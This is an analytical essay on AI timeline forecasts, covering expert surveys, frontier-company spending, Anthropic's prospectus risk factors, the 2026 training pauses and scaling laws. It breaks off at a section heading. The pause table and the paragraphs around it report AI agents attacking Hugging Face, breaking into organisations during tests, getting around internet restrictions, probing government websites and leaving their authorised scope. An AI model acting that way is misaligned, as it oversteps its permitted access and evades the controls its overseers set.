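Over eight years, the date by which researchers expect AI to be able to do every task moved 19 years closer. Twelve years of that shift occurred between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also expanded its pool from two venues to six in 2023, so part of the change may come from asking different people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions in the two rounds were nearly identical, so their wording does not explain the change.

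These dates are not the typical researcher's best guess. AI Impacts turns each respondent's answers into a curve, F_i(t), which gives the probability that the event has happened by year t. It then averages the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = (1/n) × Σ F_i(t)

The published date is the year in which F(t), the average of the members' probabilities, reaches 50%. A group could produce a date of 2047 even if a third of its members gave 90% by that year, a third gave 50% and a third gave 10%. The 2023 average reached 10% in 2027, so the researchers as a group did not dismiss Amodei's and Clark's dates, although the published date was 20 years later. AI Impacts also asked the researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their forecast was conditional on that.

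A survey with a response rate of only 10% or 15% could easily mislead. In its *FAQ* on the method, AI Impacts argues that the bias from non-response is probably small. The invitations described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other respondents. A more representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

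That is weak evidence about people who decline to take part for reasons AI Impacts can't observe. AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' forecasts are rough guesses, but argues that guesses by many informed people are better than leaving the matter to whoever makes policy.

### Every task or every occupation

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the table's date for every occupation should be no later than its date for every task. In 2023 it was 69 years later, and in 2024 it was 56 years later. Between 2016 and 2022, the two dates also moved in opposite directions, as the date for every task became slightly earlier and the date for every occupation became 26 years later.

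The gap means that researchers have no settled view of when machines will outperform people at everything. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 round "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". AI Impacts assigns question variants at random, so the differing answers came from two similar groups of people and are not evidence that individual researchers contradicted themselves.

Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because full automation of labour also requires businesses to deploy the technology. The wording of the question rules out this explanation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that AI Impacts told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

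The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating when every occupation could be automated, respondents estimated when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large but thinks the different definitions and wordings may contribute.

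In an earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate given shares of the tasks people are paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. At the median, respondents therefore expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%.

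Sarma and colleagues find that how a question is framed can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition. For example, some people estimate the probability for a given year, while others name the year for a given probability. This shift is two or three times the five-year change between 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts keeps its questions nearly constant, so changes between its survey rounds are better evidence than any single date.

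### Whether present methods are enough

Surveys that ask only for a date don't show how researchers think AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research, which included a community survey of 475 people. About 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The respondents were not a random sample of AI researchers, and roughly two-thirds worked at universities.

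The result contradicts only the strongest version of the leaders' argument, that more computing power will be enough. It is consistent with Hassabis' view that AGI may be a breakthrough or two away, and with capabilities continuing to rise. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. Companies had only recently begun selling reasoning models when the AAAI report came out, and respondents could have disagreed about whether to count them as scaling or as a new idea.

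In a newer poll, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. All of them had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that were not peer reviewed. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The poll also found that 26% thought AI could already recursively improve itself and 21% expected this within two years. But 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% thought present methods were definitely sufficient.

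If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 of the 103 researchers believe both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it is here or will be within five years. Researchers who doubt present methods may therefore still expect fast progress, because they may think the breakthrough will come soon.

The two surveys, taken 18 months apart, do not show that doubts about present methods fell from 76% to 52%, because the questions and the respondents were different. Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Cybernews also defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. That standard is much easier to meet than outperforming people at every task, which partly explains why so many of its respondents think AGI is close.

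### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly collects forecasts from the same group of computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. The institute also puts questions to superforecasters and members of the public. It asks for specific numerical forecasts and later measures their accuracy, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on insider.gr. Knowing their forecasts will be checked gives participants a reason to be careful that is absent from most surveys.

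*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey that the institute ran in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI demandingly, as AI that does better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

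An 80% chance of AGI this century, with half of that chance falling before 2050, means only about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance some years later. Respondents to the December 2024 AI Impacts survey had given a 50% chance by 2042, even though their target included physical work. One reason for the difference may be that the institute defined AGI in terms of occupations, wording that also produced much later dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

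The superforecasters' slightly earlier date for AGI is surprising because, in the pilot study cited by Bengio and colleagues, superforecasters thought a sharp acceleration much less likely than AI specialists did. Generalists can therefore be more sceptical about a sudden speed-up and still expect AGI at about the same time as the experts.

Portfolio reports that members of the public predicted slower progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The experts expect much less progress than the leaders of the main AI companies do. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

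### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about automated AI research. They write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They say it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but they see a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

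The text gives no date or probability. Its sentence about automation describes what the companies believe, so an employee could sign without sharing that belief. The signatories ask for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Amodei, Clark, Pachocki, Legg and Sutskever all signed, although their forecasts concern different events and range from 2027 to 2045.

Some signatories went further in personal comments. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that frontier labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". His experience makes the comment useful, but he volunteered it, and colleagues who were not shocked had little reason to comment.

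The signatures have the same problem. A petition has no response rate, since nobody counts the people who read it and decided not to sign. Some non-signers may have expected the same acceleration but distrusted the US government, and some signers may have signed because their chief executive had. A petition also doesn't record opposing views. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. A petition for slower development could have collected hundreds of names from the last group without showing that an equally large group wanted a faster pace.

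Opinion may have changed since then. Almost 40% of the Cybernews respondents in October 2026 wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, probably from the same poll, that more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. People with almost any forecast could want a slower pace, though those who expect rapid progress have more reason to.

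### Missing insiders and old answers

Surveys reach few of the people who build frontier models. AI Impacts thinks its surveys probably under-represent employees of frontier companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which it takes names. A larger sample drawn in the same way would not fix this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts on AI risk, only nine of the 227 who named their type of employer worked at a frontier company. Field and colleagues separate company researchers from the rest, but their group of current employees has only seven people.

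Where researchers recruit respondents can change the results considerably. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that which conference respondents attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. Those at a conference devoted to human-level AI expected it sooner, and with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences. Interviewing people who have written about recursive self-improvement could have a similar effect.

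The answers are also old by the time they are published. Field and colleagues published about six months after their last interview, and AI Impacts took about 21 months to publish the December 2024 survey. In 21 months, the best models' time horizon, as measured by METR, would grow eightfold if it doubled every seven months and 38-fold if it doubled every four. Cybernews published much sooner, but it heard from only 103 people.

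Outside researchers may also be forecasting from weaker models than insiders use. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to restrict models that can do AI research to internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do this, university researchers would be basing their survey answers on older models, even if the survey were published the day they answered it.

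## Roadmaps, spending, share-offering documents and pauses

Surveys reach few people inside the frontier companies, but those companies set targets, sign contracts, file documents with regulators and halt training runs. These actions leave little doubt that the companies take the possibility of rapid progress seriously. The actions are weaker evidence of how likely the companies think rapid progress is, because a company can reasonably spend hundreds of billions of dollars on an outcome it considers fairly unlikely.

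### Targets and danger thresholds

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, with a research intern as an earlier step, and warned that the company might completely fail to reach this goal. OpenAI repeated the 2028 date in September 2026, when it said that it had reached the intern stage.

OpenAI may have chosen an ambitious date to speed up work and attract recruits. But it kept the date for almost a year while watching its models improve, so it had probably not met an obstacle that made the date look hopeless. It also did not move the date earlier, as it might have if progress had been well ahead of plan.

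Anthropic has told investors about a similar ambition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reviews the prospectus the company published in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. He concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks after the filing, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on self-improvement. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks self-improvement is coming anyway and wants every company to approach it slowly.

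Safety frameworks also describe capabilities that a company thinks it may have to deal with. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. For AI research, "High" means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and "Critical" means fully automated research. One sign of "Critical" would be OpenAI making a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. METR's October estimate for Anthropic is a pace almost twice that of earlier years, which is well short of fivefold.

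A threshold has no date or probability attached, so it shows only that the company considers the capability possible enough to prepare for. OpenAI has already applied both levels, High and Critical, in cybersecurity. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026. In August it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. The interval of about seven months between the two designations is a rough measure of progress, because the February decision was a precaution.

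### Spending plans

Successive press reports have put OpenAI's projected spending on computing power through 2030 at about $600 billion, then $750 billion, then $856 billion, a total rise of 43%. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Much of this spending would make sense even without better models, since the same data centres run ordinary cloud services and serve today's AI to customers.

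A signed contract is harder to back out of than a projection like OpenAI's. Anthropic's contracts are now partly public, though the total depends on what is counted. Since late 2025, Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. An amended filing of 2 November puts all its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Anthropic estimates that arrangements without a fixed price could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

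TechCentral.ie calculates that $417 billion equals nearly 13 years of Anthropic's sales at the pace of early 2026. Revenue has since grown, and at the third-quarter pace the sum equals about six years of sales.

That growth also exceeded Anthropic's own plan. Amodei said in May that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a rate that would multiply them by 80 in a year, while the company had bought computing power for tenfold growth. Revenue rose another 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. The third-quarter rate compounds to about 4.4-fold a year, which is slower than planned. But over the two quarters revenue still rose about 3.6-fold, more than the 3.2-fold that tenfold annual growth implies for half a year.

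Anthropic had therefore bought too little computing power to serve its existing customers, which helps explain the contracts it signed from April onwards. In the September draft of its prospectus, it argued that future demand for advanced AI would be limited "principally by the availability of compute", according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A company short of capacity would buy more chips even if it expected its next model to be only slightly better.

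### Chips, power and finance

Chip supply is growing quickly. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. But the most advanced chips come largely from one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic lists its dependence on that company as a risk, because a natural disaster, a conflict with China or new trade restrictions could interrupt supply.

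Getting enough power depends on how long data centres take to build and whether local communities accept them. Industry estimates put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity at around $50 billion. At that price, OpenAI's $856 billion would pay for about 17 gigawatts, although some of the money will go on rent and electricity. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, drew about 0.95 gigawatts by Epoch AI's estimate, so 17 gigawatts would be equivalent to about 18 such sites. Anthropic warns that opposition to data centres has "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

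Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that training compute will keep growing until 2030 without hitting hard limits. Shortages of chips and power therefore look more likely to delay the spending plans than to stop them.

Funding is less certain, because it depends on investors continuing to believe in AI. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). Its projected spending is seven times that amount, and the rest must come from customers, lenders and further share sales. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but Mowshowitz notes that its bonds are rated one notch below investment grade.

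Anthropic's costs are also much more predictable than its income. It expects to pay SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 under their agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Payments to this one supplier would come to about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, and many of the largest can leave at short notice. The Indian Express reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

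The companies could also run into trouble together. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers, so a fall in Anthropic's sales would hurt them in all three roles. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives if AI earns less than expected. AI shares have produced nearly three-quarters of the gains in America's S&P 500 index this year, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). A disappointing year for AI models could therefore make the next ones harder to fund and prolong what would have been a temporary slowdown.

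### How little confidence an investment needs

It is tempting to reason that nobody would spend this much without being nearly sure of success. A simple model of the decision shows why that is wrong. Suppose a company can build a data centre at cost C. If AI makes strong progress, the project pays V. If it does not, the company can still earn F by running today's models on the same chips. With p as the probability of strong progress, the company should build when

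pV + (1 − p)F > C,

which, as long as V is larger than F, is the same as

p > (C − F) / (V − F).

Suppose building costs 100 (C) and would return 500 with strong progress (V) and nothing without it (F). The company should then build if it thinks the chance of strong progress is above 20%. If today's models would earn back 60 without further progress, the threshold falls to 40/440, or about 9%. If they would earn back more than 100, the company should build even if it is certain that progress has ended.

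The most important number is therefore F, and observers disagree about it. One reason to think it is high is that developers can rent out their chips. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, has agreed to supply Anthropic, a direct competitor, with up to $120.5 billion of computing power. A developer whose own models disappoint can recover some of its money this way, at least while other developers are short of chips.

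There are also reasons to think F is low. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, which suggests that customers switch quickly to new models. Models that anyone can download trail the best paid ones by only about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by TechCentral.ie. If the leaders stopped improving, free models might soon match them. The price of processing text at a given level of performance has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents.

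On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different AI models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers will evidently pay more for a better model, though the figures can't show what they would pay if its advantage disappeared. An analyst at Morningstar argues that total spending on AI would survive even a 90% price cut if usage keeps growing at its current pace. Each company would then have to compete for its share.

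Executives also say that a company may lose more by building too little than by building too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a far greater risk than overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could use surplus capacity elsewhere in its business. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that being late to superintelligence would be worse.

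Pichai's point about surplus capacity is already in the formula, as a high F. Zuckerberg's requires another term. Let L be the existing business that a company would lose if it stayed out and rivals made strong progress. The threshold becomes

p > (C − F) / (V + L − F).

With F = 60 and L = 200, it falls to about 6%. An executive who says underinvesting is the greater risk may therefore still think strong progress is unlikely.

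Being able to cancel commitments also lowers the threshold. About 80% of the commitments in Anthropic's September draft were non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company used the capacity. If a company could avoid the other fifth of the cost when progress fell short, the 20% threshold in the first example would fall to about 17%.

Outsiders can infer from spending the lowest value that p could reasonably have, given their own guesses about V and F. In all these examples, a company would build whether it put p at 25% or 95%. Likewise, the rise in OpenAI's projection from $600 billion to $856 billion doesn't necessarily mean that the company has become more confident about future models, because strong sales of its current models would justify the same increase.

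### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted its prospectus, a registration document called Form S-1, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 and made it public on 26 October. OpenAI filed confidentially in June and was reported that month to be leaning towards waiting until 2027 to sell shares. OpenAI's risk factors are not public.

The September draft of Anthropic's document described a technology the company expects and calls "Powerful AI". According to *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, this AI would be able to "exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", control laboratory equipment and work for weeks with little or no human intervention. Amodei used the same term in his June forecast, but Reuters' account of the draft gives no date for the technology's arrival.

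Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in the public version of Anthropic's IPO filing. Several concern AI that advances too fast. Anthropic warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" now that its own models contribute to its research, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. It also warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

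Other warnings concern Anthropic falling behind or earning less. The company warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors, and that the differences among advanced models "may narrow". It also writes, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates." Slower revenue growth is almost certain, since no company can multiply its revenue by ten every year for long, and it implies nothing about the models.

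None of these is a warning that AI progress in general might stall, and the press accounts named here do not quote one. That is only weak evidence that the other pages contain no such warning, because reporters were more likely to quote passages about extinction and blackmail than a paragraph on diminishing returns. The warning about narrowing differences covers part of the same risk, since followers catch up most easily when the leaders slow down.

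Anthropic's use of its own computing power helps show how seriously it takes the risk of moving too fast. In a sample week in July, it devoted 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety, and 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Most of the capacity went to other work, including the capability gains it warns about. Safety research may need less computing power than training does, so these shares don't show that the warnings are insincere.

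### How liability changes the wording

American law gives a company strong reasons to list every risk it can think of. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly registered shares can sue over a false statement or misleading omission in the registration document if it was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too. A later law protects many corporate forecasts from such suits, but it excludes initial public offerings. Courts give some protection to forecasts with specific warnings, so companies have another reason to include many warnings.

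Companies have an incentive to list even unlikely risks, because leaving out one that later materialises can cost them billions of dollars, while including one that never does costs almost nothing. Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. A listed risk is therefore good evidence that lawyers thought it conceivable, but not that executives thought it likely. Anthropic's list is still unusual. SpaceX, which had the same incentives, used 38 of its document's more than 250 pages for risks.

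The law also affects what companies say before an offering. Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June in a notice of a few sentences, published under an SEC rule that lets a company mention a planned offering without illegally promoting it. Anthropic said that the number of shares and the price had not been set, and that the notice was not an offer to sell.

Amodei spoke much more freely on stage in November 2024, when he said that nothing he had seen "leads me to expect that things will slow down", according to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*. Listeners who bought nothing because of that remark would have had little basis to sue. He still made public forecasts during the offering process, including in a September 2026 essay that appeared while the SEC was reviewing the draft.

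SEC staff influence the final wording of a share-offering document, because they can ask a company to support its business claims or to say more about its risks and contracts. The National Law Review compared successive versions of Anthropic's document and found that Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the first public filing, then filled it in a week later. The SEC doesn't prompt every change, but outsiders can't tell which sentences Anthropic would have chosen for itself. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the law firms working for Anthropic and OpenAI would word the danger to civilisation.

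A company risks misleading investors if it describes a problem as a mere possibility when it has already happened. If Anthropic's latest training runs had clearly stopped producing better models, selling shares without disclosing this would have been legally dangerous. A prospectus with no such disclosure would therefore be fairly good evidence that Anthropic knew of no stall in the autumn of 2026. It would be much weaker evidence about 2028, because the law does not require a company to predict problems it has no sign of.

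### The pauses of 2026

Both companies also stopped or delayed work in 2026. The table combines their own announcements with reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
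| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Safeguards after the same attack |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outside parties, and riskier reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks, announced on 31 August | Security, after its models broke into three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it trusted new safeguards | An agent in training got around internet restrictions |
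| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, with no new date reported | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, announced on 30 November | To slow the pace of frontier development |

Accounts of OpenAI's late-September pause differ. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, traced it to an agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

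None of the stated reasons for pausing is that training had stopped improving models. But a company that expected little from its next model would lose little by delaying it, and would rather cite safety than disappointing results. So a pause alone doesn't show whether a company's expectations are high or low, and each one has to be judged on its details.

The August pauses suggest that developers expect substantial further progress. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run as soon as it was satisfied with its safeguards, which it probably would not have done if it thought the method had no more gains to offer. Anthropic's August pause is less informative because it covered particular tests and training tasks. It implies only that the company found its existing models capable enough to cause damage outside a test.

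The late-September pause was the broadest, and OpenAI set no end date. OpenAI stopped nearly all work with its best models, which suggests that it feared what they could already do. If it also expected the next models to be much stronger, it had more reason to fix its safeguards first, but the pause would have made sense without that expectation.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September and had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, ready for internal tests before the end of the month. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, so capability seems to have kept rising inside the company while the public product did not change. If developers withhold models more often, charts of public models will show a slowdown that has not happened inside the companies.

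Anthropic's six-week delay is the only pause in the table that a company presented as a way to slow progress itself. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would do nothing alone to pace development except admit outside evaluators, and the delay goes a little further than that. Its cost depends on what Anthropic expects from the next model. If revenue is growing by 45% a quarter and the delay pushes that growth back by six weeks, each quarter's revenue will be about 16% lower than it would have been, or roughly $2.7 billion on the third-quarter figure. If the new model would have added little revenue, the cost is close to zero.

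Anthropic still released what it called its best and most powerful model ten days after Amodei's September appeal, as The Business Times points out. Holding back a finished model would have lost it sales immediately, whereas starting pretraining late loses it no sales until the date the new model would have been released.

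## Scaling laws and the training-loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Putting off pretraining, as Anthropic did in November, slows a company down only if pretraining still improves its models. Developers have long based their belief that it does on scaling laws, which predict how far the loss will fall as a training run grows. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves for their own models. OpenAI's loss barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4, then fell quickly in 2026. The fall is strong evidence that pretraining still produces gains, but weaker evidence that the faster pace will last, because OpenAI may have been catching up on work it had put off.

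### How a scaling law works

The pretraining loss depends on how much probability a model gave to the words that actually came next. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the textbook writer Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of this number over every token in a test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

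In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, Amodei among them, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, and that the curve held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted the best-known version of the law:

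L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and α set how much loss comes from the model's limited size and how fast that part shrinks as the model grows.
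- B and β do the same for the limited amount of data.

DeepMind's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Its model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

The computing power for a training run is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer with ten times as much could split the increase evenly, multiplying both N and D by √10, or about 3.16. That means 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and the loss falls to

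L ≈ 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86.

Another tenfold increase in computing power would bring the loss to about 1.81. Each tenfold increase predictably removes about 29% of the remaining distance to the floor, so each halving of that distance takes about a hundred times the computing power.

Loss also depends on how computing power is split between model size and data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. It used almost as much computing power as Chinchilla, yet the formula gives it a higher loss, 1.99. Developers had been building models that were too large for their data, partly because Kaplan's paper had recommended using most of any extra computing power to make models larger.

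In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI disputed DeepMind's constants. They recovered the results of DeepMind's training runs from a chart and refitted the formula. They calculated that error margins as narrow as DeepMind's would have required more than 600,000 runs, when DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. They estimated the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69. With their constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, and ten times the computing power lowers it to 1.92, a gain of 0.05 instead of 0.07. Both versions describe a smooth curve, but the refitted one leaves less room for improvement.

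### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after the full training run began, and the prediction was accurate. Its researchers had fitted the law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They measured the loss on OpenAI's internal codebase, which they had kept out of the training data.

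OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But it acknowledged that other abilities were harder to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A small, steady improvement in prediction can produce a sudden improvement on a task. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed on about 0.5% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed on about 60%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent leaps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. Predicting such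 a leap still requires knowing how many steps a real task has and which mistakes are fatal.

The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular ability. A model might get much better at finding flaws in a proof while its average loss on code hardly changed.

### Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

Developers can also use computing power for reinforcement learning or to let a model reason for longer before it answers. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing power for either purpose grew tenfold. This trend can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

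Public knowledge of how reinforcement learning scales is much thinner than for pretraining. The largest open study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Its authors fitted an S-curve to the success rate R:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

Here C is the computing power used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power that gives half the possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. If b is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the gain, and a hundred times C_mid gives 99%. Khatri and colleagues could predict the results of a run lasting 100,000 chip-hours from its early stages. They also found that some training methods have a higher ceiling than others, whereas many popular refinements only help a model approach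 the same ceiling faster.

The ceiling applies to one starting model, one method and one set of tasks. A developer can raise it by starting from a better pretrained model, which is one reason pretraining still matters to companies that have made most of their recent gains in other ways.

METR's time-horizon trend has steepened recently, possibly because of a temporary boost from the switch to reasoning models. A comment on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that if the boost ends soon, it will have put progress less than a year ahead of the older trend.

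Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found evidence of such a switch. Three of its four measures of capability began rising faster at about the time developers started using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, rose at a constant rate. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If this is right, some of the acceleration since 2024 is limited to the kinds of work that developers trained their models to do.

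### The apparent wall of 2024 and 2025

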